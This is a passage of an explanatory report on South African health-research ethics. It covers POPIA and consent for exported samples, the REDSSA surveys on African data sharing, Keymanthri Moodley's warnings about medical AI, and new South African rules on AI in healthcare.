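Officials and legal academics disagree about whether POPIA allows broad consent. Section 13 requires institutions to collect personal information for a "specific, explicitly defined and lawful purpose". Section 15 allows further use for research, provided that nobody publishes the information in an identifiable form. Staunton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical and practical issues to consider in the governance*, describe a workshop at which officials from the Information Regulator, which enforces POPIA, said that the law would end broad consent. Many of the legal academics there disagreed, pointing out that POPIA also aims to protect the free flow of information and that national health guidelines allow broad consent. Singh and Moodley read POPIA as the officials do, but they acknowledge that lawyers disagree and that the guidelines seem to contradict the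 law.

Section 72 allows an institution to send personal information abroad if the person consents, or if a law or contract binds the recipient to protect it adequately and limit passing it on. It also allows transfers in a few other cases. The section would not necessarily have prevented data from being sent to Sanger, since Britain has a strong data protection law.

A more serious gap concerns the samples themselves. *Who would own the HeLa cell line* (2023) argues that POPIA covers only information entered in a record, so it does not apply to a tube of blood or the genetic information inside it. POPIA would cover a donor's medical details if Stellenbosch sent them with the tube. But if a foreign laboratory sequenced the DNA, section 72 might not apply, because the genome data might not count as data that had left South Africa.

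The material transfer agreement is therefore the main protection for samples. South Africa introduced a standard one in 2018, though one of Singh and Moodley's interviewees called it unworkable. Stellenbosch said that its own contract prohibited the transfers and that its donors had never agreed to commercial use, but the university learned what had happened only through a whistleblower. POPIA adds a regulator and penalties, but neither would help an institution that has lost track of its samples.

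The rules on commercial reuse were still unsettled several years later. In May 2023 the Information Regulator published a proposed research code of conduct for public comment. *The proposed Code of Conduct for Research in South Africa* (2024) welcomed the code's progress but found important issues unresolved.

### The cost of stricter rules

Some scientists argue that stricter consent would hurt the people it is meant to protect. Jennifer Troyer, who directed H3Africa for the US National Institutes of Health, told Nordling that global studies might leave out African data collected without broad consent. Researchers would then know even less about already under-represented populations. Charles Rotimi, a geneticist born in Nigeria, warned that African scientists risked becoming too protective of their data. He asked whether their position protected communities or was "protecting ethicists and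 scientists".

Staff at Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project said that broad consent allowed researchers to use its data to study COVID-19, a disease that nobody could have named on an earlier consent form. Participants in the workshop that Staunton and colleagues describe said that some African ethics committees were overcautious as well as overworked, and that checking compliance with data protection law would probably cause more delays.

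Export rules can also be much stricter than South Africa's. *Cross-border data sharing for research in Africa* (2025) reports that Cameroon allows genetic data to leave the country for research only if an ethics body finds that the work cannot be done in Cameroon. The person whose data is being sent must also consent, and a national investigator must take part. This may encourage local research, but it could exclude Cameroonians from large international studies.

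Several African scholars replied to the critics in Nordling's article. Godfrey Tangwa, a Cameroonian philosopher, said that funders' ethics guidelines often served the funders' own needs, and that African researchers were afraid to object. Nicki Tiffin, a bioinformatician at the University of Cape Town, argued that scientists' wish to do research could not override participants' rights, and that fair treatment would make people more willing to take part. Her colleague Ambroise Wonkam, a geneticist who co-chaired H3Africa, said that in his experience most people choose the broadest tier when researchers engage with them properly.

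If Wonkam is right, researchers would lose little data under tiered consent, and it would have allowed most of the COVID-19 research too. Moodley's 2014 survey gives some reason to doubt this, because almost half of the participants wanted researchers to contact them before every reuse. But they were not choosing from a list of tiers, so the two findings are hard to compare. The administrative burden is more certain, and a university whose students carry blood samples on public transport may struggle to track what each donor has allowed.

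## The move to data sharing and artificial intelligence

Researchers can copy a dataset and send it abroad in seconds, which makes it even harder to control than a blood sample. In 2021 Moodley and Rennie won NIH funding for REDSSA, a project on how African researchers and ethics committees deal with this problem. Around the same time, Moodley began to lecture and write about AI in medicine, which depends on large collections of patient data.

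### REDSSA's plan and funding

REDSSA was one of four projects on ethical, legal and social questions in DS-I Africa, for which NIH (2021) announced about $74.5 million over five years. The programme's 19 awards also included seven for research hubs and seven for training programmes.

NIH paired these ethics projects with scientific ones. Moodley and Rennie explain in *The many faces of the big data revolution in health* (2023) that REDSSA's partner was INFORM-Africa, which used large datasets to study infections in Nigeria and South Africa and to build tools for tracking pandemics. Mobile phone data can show how people move during an epidemic, but phone users usually don't know that researchers are using it. Informed consent, which Moodley had spent years studying, offers these people little protection.

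The project had three phases, according to DS-I Africa's *Research for Ethical Data Science in Southern Africa (REDSSA)*. In the first, the team would interview researchers and other interested groups, and crowdsource ideas from the public, to develop educational materials. Ethics consultants would also work inside the research hubs. In the second, the team would turn the findings into guidance on data science, drawing on southern African ideas of solidarity and mutual benefit. In the third, it would set up a network of ethics specialists to continue the work after the grant ended.

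Stellenbosch University ran the project with UNC's Center for Bioethics. According to the university, the project's posters, pamphlets and short video show how health data travel from patients to data scientists. The team began testing these materials at Tygerberg Hospital and a private hospital in Cape Town. It planned to launch the network in 2024 and was still working on the guidance.

The university gives the grant's dates as 2021 to 2026. However, *Research for Ethical Data Science in Southern Africa (REDSSA)*, an entry in HigherGov's database of US government awards, lists a total award of $896,204 and an end date of 31 January 2025, 18 months earlier than the original one. The entry gives no reason for the change, and no NIH statement confirming or explaining it has been found. It is also unclear how much of the second and third phases the team completed.

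### Researchers say they will share

One REDSSA survey reached 160 researchers and data scientists in 43 African countries between June and September 2022. In *Data sharing and data governance in sub-Saharan Africa*, Kabanda, Cengiz and colleagues (2023) found strong support for data sharing but much less for commercial use.

| What respondents would accept | People (of 160) |
|---|---|
| Putting at least some of their data in a public repository without restrictions | 134 |
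| Putting all of their data there without restrictions | 88 |
| Sharing data if they could set privacy and ethical conditions | 141 |
| Exchanging data for co-authorship | 139 |
| Exchanging data for a chance to collaborate | 140 |
| Exchanging data for royalties | 84 |
| Exchanging data for commercial use, with profits | 66 |

Some of the article's percentages are unreliable. It reports 77.6% support for collaboration, although 140 of 160 is 87.5%, and it gives the figure for co-authorship as 89.4% in the summary but 86.9% in the detailed results. Neither error changes the overall findings.

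Kabanda and colleagues emphasise that privacy safeguards made people more willing to share. The evidence is slight, because only seven more people accepted sharing with privacy conditions than accepted unrestricted sharing of some data. The difference in acceptance between sharing some data and sharing everything is much larger, which suggests that researchers mainly want to choose what they release.

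The most common reason for not making data available electronically was that no framework required it (42%). Respondents also cited a lack of money (32%) and not having the right to release the data (27%). These answers make the high stated willingness to share less convincing, since many people who say they would share data apparently do so only when required.

About 39% of respondents said they mostly shared data by email or through services such as Dropbox, and 41% said their organisation offered no training in data management. In answers to an open question, most described no particular steps to protect shared data.

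### Ethics committees and unfamiliar data

Another REDSSA survey, begun two months earlier, went to members of research ethics committees, the group Moodley had studied in 2003 and trained through ARESA. Cengiz, Kabanda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perspectives of research ethics committee members*, invited 300 people between April and July 2022 and received 140 replies (47%) from 34 countries.

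Only 82 of the 140 respondents said that their country had a law protecting research data, and many others were unsure. The team checked the 107 definite answers that it could verify against the actual laws and found 26 wrong, including 16 from people who said their country had such a law when it did not. Only 81 respondents, or 58% of the total, therefore knew the correct answer. This is one of the survey's most useful results because it does not depend on how members rate their own abilities.

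About 74% of respondents said their committee had to review the contracts that control transfers of samples and data. These contracts were central to the Sanger dispute, and reviewing them requires legal knowledge. Two-thirds had some difficulty reviewing studies that involved data sharing. A similar share said their institution had no data access committee, a group that decides who may use a dataset and on what terms.

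Cengiz and colleagues also report that 64% of members lacked experience with data-heavy studies. They based this on how few such studies members reviewed, so the figure reflects workload more than competence. The article gives two figures for members with no training on data sharing, 14% in one place and 32% in another. Even the lower figure means that some members were judging these studies without any training on data sharing, nearly two decades after Moodley first found large differences in training between South African committees.

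Both surveys recruited people through the Stellenbosch Centre's professional networks and through referrals from those recruits. People who know a bioethics centre probably think about data ethics more than their colleagues do, so the true gaps in knowledge may be larger. The committee survey was also online, which may have excluded people without reliable internet access.

### Fear of being scooped

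Some survey respondents agreed to longer interviews, which help to explain why researchers who support sharing still hesitate to share data. *Data as scientific currency* (Chabilall, Brown and colleagues, 2024), with Moodley as senior author, reports these interviews with 16 health researchers from 16 African countries. The interviews took place in English between July 2022 and April 2023 and lasted about 45 minutes on average.

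Many interviewees worried about being scooped, or having another team publish a result first. A researcher might spend years collecting data in a clinic with unreliable electricity, then put it in a shared repository, where a richer laboratory can analyse it faster and take the credit. One interviewee said that some funders allow only a year after a study ends before the data must become public, which might be enough time for one or two papers.

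Interviewees also complained about too little recognition. One described African researchers collecting data or samples for Western partners, who did the analysis abroad and gave them little credit. Another said that during the COVID-19 pandemic people ignored those who had produced the virus sequences used to develop new tests and vaccines. Promotions depend on publications, so a researcher who provides data without becoming a co-author may damage her own career.

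The interviews also contradict the survey's optimistic findings. One researcher belonged to a consortium whose NIH funding required members to share data, but said that only two people had been willing to. This is a single account, but it shows why answers about hypothetical sharing need to be checked against what people do.

Data sharing raised a consent problem that Moodley had already encountered with blood samples. If nobody told participants that researchers might share their data, someone has to decide later whether sharing is acceptable, and interviewees did not know whether the researcher or the committee should decide. They also asked what would happen if a company used genomic data to develop a product without the participants' agreement. The people who provided the data might never be able to afford the product.

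They had little help from the law. Some countries had no comprehensive data protection law, and one interviewee worked under institutional procedures that carried no legal penalties. Another suspected that politicians with more urgent problems would consider the subject "a luxury".

Chabilall and colleagues had hoped to interview more people. They blame the low response on heavy workloads, power cuts and poor internet connections. They again relied on Stellenbosch's networks. With one person per country, the study can identify problems but not show how common they are or how countries differ.

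### Moodley's warnings about medical AI

Moodley made her main public statements on AI between September 2022 and January 2024, beginning before the release of ChatGPT. In the 2022 lecture that Basson reports, she discussed triage algorithms, which help doctors decide who should get scarce treatment such as a ventilator. She said the algorithms had matched a team of professionals at choosing patients in some settings but were not foolproof.

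Her main example of bias was the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from the light that passes through. Some models gave readings that were too high for people with darker skin, so a patient who needed urgent treatment could appear well. A standard oximeter is not an AI system, but the example shows how a medical device can fail a group of patients if its makers do not test it on enough people from that group.

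Five months later, Moodley and Rennie (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT has many uses* that the chatbot could save doctors time by drafting sick notes and letters to medical insurers. They also considered more serious uses, such as choosing which patients get kidney dialysis. They warned that the chatbot invented references, that patients might not understand what they were consenting to, and that poorer countries could lose access if the free version disappeared.

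Chatbots can now search the web, which weakens Moodley and Rennie's complaint that ChatGPT could not provide the latest references because its training data had an end date. They also wrote that any patient details a doctor entered would become part of the information the chatbot used in future. This depends on the provider's terms and settings, but a doctor who uses an ordinary public account without checking them still puts confidentiality at risk.

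In January 2024 Moodley gave South African doctors a fuller account of the risks. She borrowed the term "ethical debt" for the problems that build up when people develop and use AI tools without fully examining the ethical consequences. The term comes from "technical debt", the problems engineers leave for later when they release software too quickly. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool without checking how it performs on black patients saves time at first but may harm its patients later.

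She expected bias to come mainly from existing medical data. Researchers have often left women, children, people with disabilities and some ethnic groups out of clinical studies, so an algorithm trained on those studies may serve these groups badly. She also worried about automation bias, the tendency to overlook a machine's mistakes, and about doctors losing skills they no longer practise. For example, a doctor who relies on software to read scans may become less able to notice when the software is wrong.

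Moodley connected AI most directly with her earlier work when she discussed who benefits from it. She compared collecting data from poorer countries with what had happened to biological samples, citing her 2014 survey of research participants and her article on the Sanger dispute. Companies can obtain health data for little or nothing, train a product on it and sell the product back to the country the data came from. *Between the hype and harm*, a review of research on AI and marginalised populations in sub-Saharan Africa, found the same concern, called "data colonialism", in several studies.

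Most of these arguments were already common in AI ethics. Moodley organised her 2024 discussion around WHO's 2021 principles, and her 2022 lecture ended with very similar ones. Recent biographies, apparently based on her own account, list her as a member of WHO's expert group on ethics and AI, but they do not show when she joined or whether she helped write any of WHO's guidance. Her more distinctive contribution was to apply the principles to South African medicine and connect them with the history of exported samples.

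She also wrote, mistakenly, that hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as facts, "occur during reinforcement learning", a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. A model can already produce false statements after the first stage, when it has only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning can then make them more common if it rewards confident guesses, or less common if it rewards admitting uncertainty. The mistake does not affect her practical point that a doctor should not trust a medical claim just because a chatbot makes it.

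### Whether AI should only assist doctors

Moodley concluded that a hybrid approach, in which AI "augments" human care, seemed prudent. She calls this augmented intelligence. For example, an AI system might flag a suspicious area on a scan, but a doctor would examine it, talk to the patient and decide what to do.

One study she cited supports this better than her description suggests. She wrote that AI screening systems in Sweden had found 20% more breast cancers than human readers and cut screening time by 44%. But the trial of 80,000 women compared the usual reading by two specialists with reading by specialists who had AI support, so it tested the kind of cooperation she recommends rather than a machine working alone.

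Evidence also comes from Africa. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes, but the clinicians made the final decisions. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The share of patients who later said they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI had an interest in the result because its model powered the tool.

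The Kenyan results suggest that AI support can prevent mistakes in busy clinics with limited resources, like those where Moodley started her career. However, the study compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who didn't, so it doesn't show whether a clinician with AI does better than AI alone. This matters for her argument because if the software alone became more accurate than a doctor using it, a doctor who overruled it could make care worse. Moodley would still have other reasons to keep doctors in charge, since she considers trust, empathy and physical examination part of good care, and a study that only counts errors cannot measure their value.

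It is also unclear how much of this applies to South Africa yet. Chipps, Sibindi and colleagues reviewed 35 articles published since 2020 in *Use of artificial intelligence in healthcare in South Africa* (2025), and found that most concerned conventional machine learning. These systems typically make a specific prediction from patient data, and don't raise all the same problems as a chatbot that can be asked anything.

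### Who pays when AI causes harm

Moodley wanted legislation to treat negligence involving robots in the same way as negligence by doctors. She pointed out that a doctor can go wrong either by following bad advice from an AI tool or by rejecting good advice.

Donnelly (2022), in *First Do No Harm*, had already suggested a more radical change. In South African negligence cases, a patient generally has to show that someone was at fault. Suppose an AI tool misses a tumour that a careful doctor could not have seen either. The doctor has behaved reasonably, and the patient may not be able to prove that the developer was careless, particularly if nobody can explain how the tool reached its answer. A seriously harmed patient could therefore receive no compensation.

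Donnelly therefore proposed that South Africa consider strict liability, under which a patient can receive compensation without proving fault. Compulsory insurance would help pay for this, and new product liability rules would cover developers and manufacturers. This would help the patient in the example more than Moodley's approach, which still seems to depend on finding negligence. But insurance costs could discourage companies from offering useful tools in South Africa, especially to public clinics with little money. Donnelly also worried about holding back innovation, and criticised the Health Professions Council's existing telemedicine guidelines as too restrictive.

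### New South African rules since 2024

In January 2024 Moodley listed several gaps in South Africa's rules on AI. The national research ethics guidelines had no section on AI, although one was in preparation. The Health Professions Council had no AI guidance for doctors, and the country had no law specifically about AI. Regulators have since at least partly filled the first two gaps.

The National Health Research Ethics Council published new research guidelines later in 2024. The guidelines list 11 questions for ethics committees to ask about AI studies, including whether a system suits South African conditions and how researchers will protect vulnerable groups. The council also advises committees to consult data scientists and tells researchers to use formal agreements when they transfer data. The guidelines address several weaknesses that REDSSA found, but the questions will only help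 committee members who understand the answers.

In September 2025 the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority set out requirements for medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers must provide evidence that a device is safe and effective, deal with bias, and monitor the device's performance after it goes on sale. Monitoring is important because an AI system's accuracy can decline when patients or equipment change. The regulator has promised more guidance on generative AI and on systems that keep learning after approval.

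The Health Professions Council announced its guidance, Booklet 20, in December 2025. The booklet allows AI to support a health professional's judgement but never to replace it, and makes the professional fully accountable for the decision. This is very close to Moodley's idea of augmented intelligence, but no source credits her with a part in Booklet 20 or the other two documents. She had served on the council that issued the research guidelines, but by her own account her term ended in 2012.

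An AI task team from the South African Medical Association welcomed Booklet 20's general direction but found it hard to apply. The team had commented on a draft in early 2025 and says the Council did not consider its suggestions. One of its main criticisms is that the booklet does not define meaningful human oversight. Section 71 of POPIA restricts decisions that seriously affect a person if a machine makes them alone. A doctor who approves every AI recommendation without reading it might technically be involved, but the patient would get no real protection.

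The task team wanted different safeguards for different levels of risk. A tool that books appointments would need little more than a privacy notice, while one that helps diagnose patients would need specific consent, testing on local patients and regular audits. The team also asked for a standard consent form that explains what the AI does, where the patient's data go and when the patient can refuse.

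Its criticism about accountability comes closest to Moodley's unanswered request for a liability law. The Council can discipline a doctor registered in South Africa but has no power over a foreign software company. If the company's product is faulty, the doctor may therefore be blamed for a mistake she could not have detected. The task team wants companies that sell AI to South African health services to agree to settle disputes in the country. That would make it easier to pursue a foreign developer, but a patient might still have to prove that somebody was negligent.
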